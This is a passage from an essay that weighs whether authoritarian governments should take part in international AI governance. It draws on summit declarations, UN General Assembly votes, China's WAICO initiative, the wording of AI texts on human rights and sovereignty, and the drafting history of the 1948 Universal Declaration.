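Another reply is that the test will misplace some states but may still be better than the alternative. A voting age of eighteen excludes some sensible seventeen-year-olds and admits some foolish adults. Countries keep it because letting officials judge each person's good sense would be far worse. Similarly, without an agreed test for AI negotiations, the host government may just invite governments it is friendly with.

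This reply is sound but leaves open where to draw the line. That should depend partly on how serious each mistake would be. Wrongly excluding India would leave 1.4 billion people unrepresented by their government, whereas wrongly admitting Orbán's Hungary would have given a seat to a government of fewer than ten million. A cautious rule could exclude only those governments that Freedom House rates Not Free and V-Dem also places clearly among the autocracies. It would exclude China and Russia, which Freedom House scores at 9 and 12 out of 100, and admit India, Hungary and the United States. The excluded governments would rule at most 40 per cent of humanity instead of 74 per cent.

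Such a rule mostly avoids the objection that it excludes democracies. The Chinese government would still object to the judges, and the rule would admit some governments that rig their elections with moderate skill.

### Judging conduct on AI instead

Negotiators could also ignore regime type and ask how a government uses AI. They might admit any state that does not use it to persecute peaceful critics and that lets people challenge automated decisions. This approach answers the symmetry objection most directly, because it applies the same test to Washington and Beijing, and it avoids arguments about what a democracy is. Freedom House finds that governments from dictatorships to democracies have used digital surveillance to restrict basic freedoms, and that the resulting losses of free expression are concentrated in weaker democracies. Serbian authorities reportedly put spyware on the devices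 of dozens and perhaps hundreds of people, sometimes while holding them for questioning. A test based on conduct could count this against Serbia however its regime is classified.

Conduct is difficult to observe, however, especially where the press is less free. Outsiders know about the Serbian spyware partly because civil society groups there can still investigate it and warn people. A state that had jailed all such groups might appear to behave better. Negotiators could treat a refusal to allow inspections as evidence against a government, as Buchanan and Keohane suggest for secretive institutions, but democracies with large intelligence services might also refuse.

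A conduct test also judges each area separately, so it has the same weakness. A government could keep its AI systems within the rules and silence its critics by older methods. Burundi's score for personal expression fell to zero around a 2018 referendum, when the intelligence services stepped up surveillance and a ruling-party militia reportedly beat people who publicly opposed the proposal, neither of which required AI.

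Good conduct also doesn't show that a government has the right to speak for its people. The military council could pass the test by keeping its promise of human review, but other governments would learn nothing about what the country's people value.

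## Authoritarian states at AI summits and the UN

Nobody has applied a test of this kind to international talks on AI. The governments that hosted the AI summits chose whom to invite, and every member state has a seat in the UN General Assembly, however its government came to power. Authoritarian governments have used this access to draft and sign texts and to host the talks, while some of the most important refusals to endorse such texts have come from democracies.

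### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023 and invited China, though some British politicians objected. The texts from that summit and the next three had very different groups of supporters.

| Summit | Text | Supporters | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
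| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Not in the group | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Signed | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Endorsed | Endorsed |

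China refused to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, but Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Rwanda and Türkiye all signed it, so the refusal was not part of a wider authoritarian boycott. The leaders' declaration came from a smaller group, which had also met without China on the second day at Bletchley to discuss testing AI models. Every country in this group was a democracy, with the arguable exception of Singapore. Britain and South Korea thus avoided choosing between including and excluding China by holding a wide meeting and a narrow one at the same summit.

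China signed the Paris text, but two democracies, Britain and the United States, refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there against heavy regulation and against partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI. A year later the United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, alongside China, Russia and Iran.

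The New Delhi list is the longest, but authoritarian governments are under-represented on it. Freedom House's recent ratings classify 17 of the 90 countries listed by India's Ministry of External Affairs as Not Free. Fewer than a third of all Not Free countries endorsed the text, compared with more than half of all other countries. The list includes no reasons for absences. The democracies South Africa and Argentina are missing, as are Vietnam and North Korea. Some governments may have refused to endorse the text, and others may never have sent anyone.

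### Adoption without a vote

The General Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, which means only that no state asks for a vote. It adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, this way in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China was one of them. In July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, again without a vote. China led the drafting, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors.

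Besides endorsing other governments' texts, China wrote one that most democracies could accept, and it attracted more co-sponsors than the American resolution had. The two rivals also sponsored each other's resolutions. Each may have agreed with the other's text or may have been returning a favour, and the list of sponsors does not show which.

A government can be counted as part of a consensus even when it says it disagrees. In September 2024, as the UN General Assembly was about to adopt the Pact for the Future, Russia proposed an amendment. The Pact is a broad declaration on international cooperation, and an annex to it, the Global Digital Compact, covers AI. UN (2024) coverage of the meeting describes the amendment as a call for non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and for the primacy of talks between governments, which would have played down the role of civil society and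 business.

Other governments stopped Russia with a procedural vote. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that the Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia’s objection* lists the seven opponents as Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran. All seven are authoritarian, but so are many of the states that voted for the motion. V-Dem counts at most 95 democracies, so they could not have cast all 143 votes, and the Republic of Congo is an autocracy.

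The Assembly's president then announced that the Assembly had adopted the Pact by consensus. Russia's deputy foreign minister said his country was distancing itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. Argentina, a democracy, also dissociated itself from the Pact. Citing the Compact as the agreed view of 193 states leaves out these statements.

In the Compact, states promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. The Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The UN summary of the meeting where the resolution was adopted shows that its supporters understood the agreement differently. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed sovereignty and equity, and said the bloc's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had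 compromised its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of people from outside government.

The United States let this resolution pass without asking for a vote, although that same morning it demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote no. Six months later, it called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Evidently, either its silence in August did not mean agreement or its view had changed by February, and the record of the consensus does not show which.

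### Recorded votes

When a state asks for a recorded vote, each government has to take a side or publicly avoid taking one. Four recorded votes since 2024 show which governments opposed which proposals. The first took place in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, and the others in the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
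| Military uses of AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Human control of nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Appointment of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |

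The 2024 vote on military AI is the only one of the four that looks like a split between democracies and autocracies, though most authoritarian governments voted in favour. UN coverage lists the six abstaining states as Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria, so no democracy withheld its support. The full Assembly confirmed the result on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024).

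By 2025 the United States had changed sides. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that both countries opposed a new version of the military resolution in committee. The US government said it would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI. The full Assembly still adopted the text, by 167 votes to 5. A new US president had taken office between the 2024 and 2025 votes. Elections are meant to allow such changes in policy, although few American voters can have had this resolution in mind. A democracy's support for a text on AI may therefore last only until the next change of government.

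The other vote in December 2025 was on a demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. The UN lists nine states against it. Five are democracies, but six have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to have them. The vote on autonomous weapons split states along similar lines. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those abstaining, together with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. These five European democracies are on or near Russia's border and may not want to give up a weapon that could help defend them. On military questions, a government's security situation seems to predict its vote at least as well as its type of regime does.

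The United States was one of two countries to vote against the scientific panel. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. The American delegate began her objection with "With sovereignty in mind", which shows that authoritarian governments are not the only ones to use this argument against global rules. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who reportedly helped to run a leading state-owned bank and so might have a conflict of interest. The UN record gives 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions, so 72 of the 193 members did not vote. A recorded vote gives more information about governments' positions than a consensus decision, but it doesn't show what those 72 governments thought.

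### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 UN members attended, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because all 193 members were entitled to take part whether or not they sent anyone.

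Two UN ambassadors chaired the meeting, one from Estonia, a liberal democracy, and the other from El Salvador, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy. The United States had voted against the panel whose first report the meeting was to discuss, but it still took part, sending a White House adviser instead of a minister.

Joint statements made it difficult to tell what individual governments thought. *Dialogue as Governance* notes that the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. This omission is not reliable evidence of the views of the bloc's members, or of the authoritarian governments among them. Uruguay, a democracy in the bloc that had spoken for it at the UN in February, called in its own statement for AI grounded in human rights law. Japan, which is not in the bloc, also left human rights out of its statement.

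The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put first capacity-building, which here means helping countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. This result combines democratic and authoritarian governments, so it provides little evidence about how they differ. It does suggest that governments' priorities can differ from those of others interested in AI, though the companies, academics and campaigners who send submissions to the UN are not a representative sample of the public.

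By September the subject had reached the Security Council, where China and Russia have permanent seats and could not be removed for being undemocratic. France called a meeting there on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

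President Erdoğan of Türkiye, which Freedom House rates Not Free, made the most ambitious proposal for binding rules that week when he called for a UN convention on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) discusses his speech alongside that of Argentina's elected president, Javier Milei, who promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Finland and Norway, both democracies, launched a separate appeal for independent testing and common standards. Support for strong global rules on AI therefore does not follow regime type either, although a government that wants a convention may disagree sharply with Finland about its contents.

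### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. For a year no country publicly joined, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be headquartered. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organisation's aims as international cooperation on AI and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

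Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed at the end of the month. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. WAICO is therefore a treaty organisation, unlike the summits, where each host produced a declaration and then handed over to the next country.

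*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists WAICO's first 37 members. They fall into the following groups under Freedom House's recent ratings.

| Rating | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Not Free | 23 | Algeria, Belarus, Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Russia, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam |
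| Partly Free | 10 | Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Pakistan, Serbia, Togo, Zambia |
| Free | 4 | Brazil, Dominica, Senegal, South Africa |

Not Free countries make up about 62 per cent of this list, compared with 19 per cent of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. V-Dem also classifies several of the Partly Free members, including Georgia, Pakistan and Serbia, as autocracies, so the authoritarian share is higher on its measure.

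SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, since recent national totals add up to about 40 per cent of the world's population. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population. Most nations had not joined by the launch, and India, the United States and every member of the EU are outside. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and made the inclusion argument, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table.

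Any state may join WAICO, whose first priority is to widen access to AI technology through training, joint research and technical cooperation. That is attractive to Senegal or Dominica, which cannot build advanced AI systems themselves. Under the founding agreement, a council of members makes decisions, but the members had not settled the organisation's leadership when SESEC described it. SESEC therefore leaves open whether the smaller members will shape WAICO's work or simply adopt standards led by China.

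In Shanghai, China's authoritarian government issued the invitation, and two democracies, Brazil and South Africa, accepted. Debates about exclusion usually assume instead that democracies decide who may take part. Democracies that refuse to negotiate AI values with China can keep it out of their own agreements, but they cannot stop it from writing others or stop other democracies from signing them.

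Many of WAICO's members also take part in international agreements with countries outside it. Nineteen of the 37 had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months before the signing in Shanghai. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, only three weeks before its president praised China's leadership at the launch of WAICO. The American government was evidently willing to work with an authoritarian state on supply chains, and the Kazakh government saw no need to choose between Washington and Beijing.

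## Human rights, democracy and sovereignty in AI texts

Critics of inclusion expect an agreement with authoritarian governments to contain less about human rights and democracy, and more about national sovereignty, than an agreement among democracies. Governments have produced enough texts on AI since 2021 to check this.

The earliest of the ten AI texts in the table is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Inter Press Service reported that UNESCO's 193 member states agreed on the text in November 2021 and that they can apply it voluntarily. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's own proposal in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The other eight texts came later.

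| Text | Human rights | Democracy | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | A core value | Among the things AI affects | States must respect it in the use of data |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Absent; "rights and interests of humanity" instead | One of "humanity's common values" | Twice, on selling AI abroad and on interference |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Three times, as something to protect or realise | Absent | Absent |
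| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Throughout; states should stop using AI that cannot comply | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Something to "protect and promote" | "Democratic values", also to "protect and promote" | Absent |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Present, with a reference to "each state's obligations" | Absent | Absent |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | States must respect them | Absent | Absent |
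| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Human rights law is a foundation | Only the integrity of "democratic processes" | Absent |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | AI should be "human rights based" | Absent | Absent |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Absent | Only of access to AI | "Respecting national sovereignty" |

Human rights appear in eight of the ten texts, and China agreed to six of those eight. The most demanding human rights clause in a UN text on AI is in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), better known as resolution 78/265. In it, the General Assembly, which includes all UN members, called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive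 AI* (2024), from a small group made up almost entirely of democracies, goes further on democracy but is less specific about human rights. It calls for more international cooperation to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights".

Several texts leave room for national differences without mentioning sovereignty. At Bletchley, the governments at the AI Safety Summit (2023) allowed for policies that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". How much such a phrase weakens a text depends on where it appears. In resolution 78/265, a similar phrase covers the ways states promote safe AI, but the paragraph on human rights has no such qualifier. The qualifier near the end of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers the whole text, because governments promised to implement all of it while "respecting national policies and priorities".

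### Shared words with different meanings

The choice between "human-centric" and "people-centred" is weak evidence of a political difference, though the terms can look like rival slogans. The leaders in Seoul linked "human-centric AI" to democratic values and human rights. China's initiative uses the phrase "people-centered approach", as does the founding agreement of WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But the Chinese phrase in the initiative, *yi ren wei ben*, means roughly "taking people as the root", and a translator could just as well have written "human-centric". Resolution 78/311 uses both terms in a single sentence, and "people-centred" there comes from a 2003 UN summit on the information society.

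It matters more whether "people" means each person or the population as a whole. Suppose a city installs face-recognition cameras, thefts fall by a third, and the system mistakes a courier for a thief. An official who thinks of the population can call the system people-centred, because nearly everyone is safer. Someone who thinks of each person will want the courier to be able to see the evidence and get the mistake corrected. China's initiative puts more emphasis on the population. It makes respect for "the rights and interests of humanity" a premise of AI development, alongside "ensuring social security", which in the Chinese version means the safety of society, not pensions. But it also calls for personal privacy and for AI that does not discriminate by ethnicity or belief.

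"Human rights" is similarly ambiguous. Liberals usually mean claims that individuals can make against their own governments. But in 1986 the General Assembly also declared a right to development, and the Compact includes it without ranking it above or below the others. A government can therefore say it is advancing human rights by connecting remote villages to the internet, even if it jails people for what they post online.

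Some AI texts give rights to countries. Under China's initiative, all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, quotes a 2025 statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. The statement puts "digital sovereignty and the right to development" at the centre of AI governance. A poor country may well have a just complaint if richer ones stop it from buying chips, but resolving that complaint does not address any just complaints its citizens have against their own government.

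"Democratic" is the term used furthest from its usual meaning. In the New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, "democratizing AI resources" means making them cheaper and easier to get, and the endorsers took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. A dictator could meet this goal by giving every university free computing time. Technology companies had used "democratise" in this way for years, so its use here doesn't show that the drafters chose it to please dictators. China's initiative uses "democracy" in a political sense, listing it with peace and freedom among humanity's common values. Beijing conceded little by including it, since it already calls its own system a democracy.

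Sovereignty can protect a weak country from a strong one. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides* (2026). Many elected governments would agree. But under China's initiative, anyone who supplies AI abroad should "strictly abide" by local law, and the Chinese version, in Wang's translation, adds that suppliers should accept local jurisdiction. Local law may require censorship. China's 2023 rules, for example, require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion. A supplier who followed the initiative would obey rules like these in any country that had them.

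### Constructive ambiguity

In diplomacy, constructive ambiguity is the deliberate use of wording that each side can interpret in its own way. It lets negotiators agree on a text without first settling their disagreements.

*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the China-led General Assembly resolution 78/311, notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder the development of AI, but names no such actions. Whether or not its drafters intended this, a Chinese diplomat can read the phrase as a criticism of American restrictions on technology, while an American can read it as a reference to cyberattacks. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador praised the positive American role in the process and strongly criticised a proposed US rule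 on investment in Chinese technology.

Vague wording can also leave no way to judge whether a state has kept its promises. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) describes how the Compact grew vaguer as negotiators sought broad consensus. Governments promised that their surveillance laws would comply with international law, but the text leaves out legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, the principles a judge would use to decide whether a particular law complies. Civil society groups had wanted the Compact to apply these principles to mass surveillance. Negotiators also reduced the role of an advisory service run by the UN human rights office. The service will now help states only "upon request", and a government that spies on its critics is unlikely to ask.

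More than ten states objected to a late draft of the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). That number does not show whether they wanted a weaker or stronger text. Democracies with large intelligence services also have reasons to avoid strict tests for surveillance.

At least one change is hard to classify as a gain or a loss. The first draft based digital cooperation on international law "including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights", and the final version replaced the Declaration with "international human rights law". The new wording is firmer in one way, because the Declaration is not a treaty. But much of human rights law binds only states that have ratified the relevant treaties, and China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. Supporters and opponents of strong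 rights language could therefore both be content with the change.

Wording matters even in non-binding texts because UN negotiators find it easier to repeat language that governments have already accepted. In its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the civil society group Global Partners Digital called resolution 78/265 an important precedent and asked negotiators to build on the resolution's human rights language. They did so only partly, as the Global Digital Compact has a section on human rights but lacks the resolution's call to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

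Omissions can also become precedents, and a government that wants to keep human rights out of the next summit text can now cite New Delhi. Defenders of the declaration could reply that its endorsers meant it to complement existing initiatives, so their earlier promises still stand. The same defence could be made of China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Wang finds that the plan stresses respect for national sovereignty and lets developing countries pursue AI "in line with their national conditions". It calls for privacy protection but does not deal with freedom of expression or access to information. However, its opening lines, in the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025), include the aim of delivering on the commitments in the Compact, which include upholding human rights law and refraining from internet shutdowns.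 Anyone may hold Beijing to these commitments, but someone who read only the plan would not know about them.

### What governments said in Geneva

Governments speaking at the Global Dialogue did not have to agree on a common text, so their speeches show which words they chose themselves. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. Human rights were left out by Japan, Türkiye, the bloc known as the Group of 77 and China, and a group of states, co-chaired by China and Zambia, that promotes help for developing countries in building AI capacity. The analysis concludes that jurisdictions are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights.

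Human rights may well divide governments, but these omissions are weak evidence of it. Japan had signed the Seoul Declaration and the Paris Statement, both of which include human rights, and nothing suggests that it had changed its mind. Speakers also had themes to address, and Jia's, "Bridging AI Divides", naturally leads to training and infrastructure. A government that mentions human rights in a short speech probably cares about being seen to support them, but an omission may only reflect limited time and a different subject.

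Access to AI technology was the recurring theme. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that many developing countries are willing to consider China's state-centred approach but also see value in human rights safeguards, and that they have not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push. If so, the bloc may be silent on rights more because it ranks them below access than because it rejects them.

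### Whether inclusion thins the text

The best way to test whether authoritarian governments are responsible for thin wording would be to compare two texts that differ only in who joined them. Two texts from Seoul come closest. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU committed themselves to "democratic values". A day later, the same governments joined 17 others, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). This second text does not mention democracy, although the governments that signed both presumably still believed in it.

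This is the best evidence that inclusion has a drawback, but it is not conclusive. The larger group also brought in India, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico, whose governments may have had their own views on the wording. The ministers wrote mostly about testing AI models and setting limits on risk, which gave them less reason to discuss democracy. They kept a reference to human rights as something AI could help to protect. In a passage on chemical and biological weapons, they also affirmed the importance of human rights law "in accordance with each state's obligations", a qualifier that suits a government that has accepted few obligations.

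The wording of the UN's 2024 texts on AI varied while the membership stayed the same. In March the General Assembly called on states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. In July it adopted the Chinese resolution, which has no such clause. Its description of trustworthy AI follows the March text closely but leaves out "privacy preserving". In September the Global Digital Compact added promises on internet shutdowns and the free flow of information. Authoritarian states had seats throughout, so their presence alone cannot explain these differences.

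Which country led the drafting may explain more. The United States led in March and China in July, and the Chinese-led text has less on privacy. But that text was about help for developing countries, so its drafters had less reason to discuss privacy, and they still required "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". Basu describes the July resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty. The resolution does not use the word "sovereignty", although its repeated references to "national needs, policies and priorities" are close to that idea.

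The sharpest change came between the Paris and New Delhi summits. The signatories at the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris wanted AI to be "human rights based", but the New Delhi text a year later did not include the phrase. China, Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates joined both texts, so they had already accepted human rights language. Russia, Iran and Cuba had joined none of the earlier summit texts, and one of them might have objected to the phrase. But all three had let resolution 78/265, which also mentions human rights, pass without asking for a vote.

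India had also replaced France as host, and it organised the summit around seven themes, including skills, energy and access to AI. None of the themes was about rights, and much of the declaration takes note of voluntary initiatives under them. The Indian government had signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, so it had no fixed objection to human rights language either, but it may have had little interest in adding any.

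The United States had also changed course. It led the drafting of resolution 78/265 under President Biden, then refused to sign in Paris under President Trump. Basu reports that at the start of 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, an intergovernmental group that promotes human rights online. In New Delhi its delegation promoted American dominance in AI hardware and software. The declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which fits American policy better than the Paris text did. The government that had done most to put human rights into the UN's first resolution on AI was no longer pressing for them. That seems at least as likely a cause of their removal as the arrival of a few new dictatorships, though none of this proves that Washington asked anyone to remove them.

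Including authoritarian governments therefore probably makes it harder to endorse democracy as a political system, as the Seoul leaders did. The evidence that it keeps human rights out of the texts is much weaker. These comparisons may understate the effect of inclusion, because negotiators sometimes leave a clause out of the first draft when they expect China or Saudi Arabia to reject it, and the final wording doesn't show this.

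### The UNESCO clause

Of the ten texts, the UNESCO Recommendation has the most direct clause on repression by governments. Under this clause, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and rewarding or punishing them accordingly. China accepted the clause along with every other member, so including authoritarian governments does not always weaken a text.

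UNESCO's drafting process probably helped, because 24 independent experts wrote the first draft and governments that disliked a clause had to argue for removing it. The United States was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023, so the case shows what authoritarian states would accept in 2021, but not what they and the United States would both have accepted.

A government can also accept strong words because it does not expect to act on them. This is one form of hollowing, which means weakening a norm, in wording or in practice, so that repressive states can sign it without changing anything. Inter Press Service pointed out at the time that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the guidelines, called such technologies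 invasive but did not name any country.

The clause does not define its terms, so China could say that it applied to others. Risse explains in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that China's social credit system is a patchwork of local experiments, rules for companies and national blacklists, not the single national score that Western accounts often describe. A Chinese official could therefore deny that the country practises social scoring. Mass surveillance is harder to deny in Xinjiang. Risse describes how the authorities there have combined face-recognition cameras, DNA collection and compulsory phone software to monitor and detain Uyghurs, though the government can still call this counter-terrorism.

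A precise definition would have tested China's agreement more seriously. If the clause had named blacklists that stop people from buying train tickets, or cameras that track an ethnic minority, Beijing might have refused it. Some democracies might have objected as well. The EU's AI law bans social scoring and most live face recognition in public places, but according to Risse, critics object that it still permits biometric surveillance under broadly defined exceptions for national security.

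## How the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was drafted

Nobody can yet know whether the AI texts will gain authority over time, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights offers some evidence. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948. Undemocratic governments had taken part in every stage of the drafting, and people around the world still appeal to it.

### The drafters and their governments

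The UN's new Commission on Human Rights, which had eighteen member states and was chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, drafted the declaration. In 1947 John Humphrey, a Canadian who directed the UN's human rights division, wrote an outline, and the French lawyer René Cassin revised it. Governments received a full draft around the end of the year. The commission adopted a new version in June 1948, and the General Assembly sent it to its Third Committee, which deals with social questions and includes every UN member state. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the committee spent 81 meetings on the draft that autumn.

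| Drafter | Spoke for | Government in 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleanor Roosevelt | United States | Elected, though southern states kept most Black citizens from voting |
| René Cassin | France | Elected, with a large colonial empire |
| P. C. Chang | China | Nationalist Party rule, during a civil war |
| Charles Malik | Lebanon | Elected, in a vote widely seen as rigged |
| Hernán Santa Cruz | Chile | Elected, but banned the Communist Party that year |
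| Hansa Mehta | India | Newly independent, with no general election until 1951 |
| Minerva Bernardino | Dominican Republic | Dictatorship of Rafael Trujillo |
| Andrei Vyshinsky | Soviet Union | Dictatorship of Joseph Stalin |

These drafters' contributions had little to do with how their governments came to power. Mehta persuaded her colleagues to change "all men" in the draft to "all human beings". Bernardino worked for one of the harshest regimes in the Americas, yet she pressed for an explicit statement that men and women have equal rights, and the preamble contains one. Chang was among the most influential drafters, although he had almost no popular mandate. His government had never won a free national election, and by the end of 1949 it had lost the mainland.

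### The state, social rights and colonies

The Soviet bloc had six votes. Three belonged to the Soviet Union and two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own UN seats. The other three belonged to Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which usually voted with Moscow on the Declaration. Lukina (2017), in *Soviet Union and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, argues that the bloc had a different idea of rights and was not just hostile to them. Western lawyers thought of rights mainly as protections from the government, while Soviet lawyers thought of them mainly as what people should receive from it.

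The Soviet delegates asked more for guarantees of social rights than for new rights. For instance, they wanted the right to life to include protection from hunger, and freedom of the press to include access to printing equipment. Roosevelt replied that the United States did not think social rights obliged governments to provide anything by direct action. The commission had already partly accommodated the Soviet view in Article 22, which says that everyone is entitled to economic and social rights "through national effort and international co-operation", in line with each state's resources. The Soviet bloc also helped to secure equal pay for equal work, although Latin American governments influenced the social articles at least as much.

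A more fundamental dispute concerned the state's role in human rights. Vyshinsky, who had been the chief prosecutor at Stalin's show trials, told the Assembly that human rights "could not be conceived outside the State", arguing that they are an illusion unless a state guarantees them. Rights do need state support, since a right to a fair trial is worth little without courts. But this need gives states duties and does not establish that they may decide what their people's rights are. Vyshinsky also said that the interests of state and individual coincided in the Soviet Union because it no longer had rival classes, a claim that is hard to reconcile with its imprisonment of people in labour camps.

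The debate ended with a series of votes, which the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948) records.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet: postpone the Declaration to the next session | 6 | 45 | 3 |
| Soviet: add self-determination and the rights of national minorities | 8 | 34 | 14 |
| Soviet: protect the spread of "democratic views" and deny free speech to fascists | 6 | 41 | 9 |
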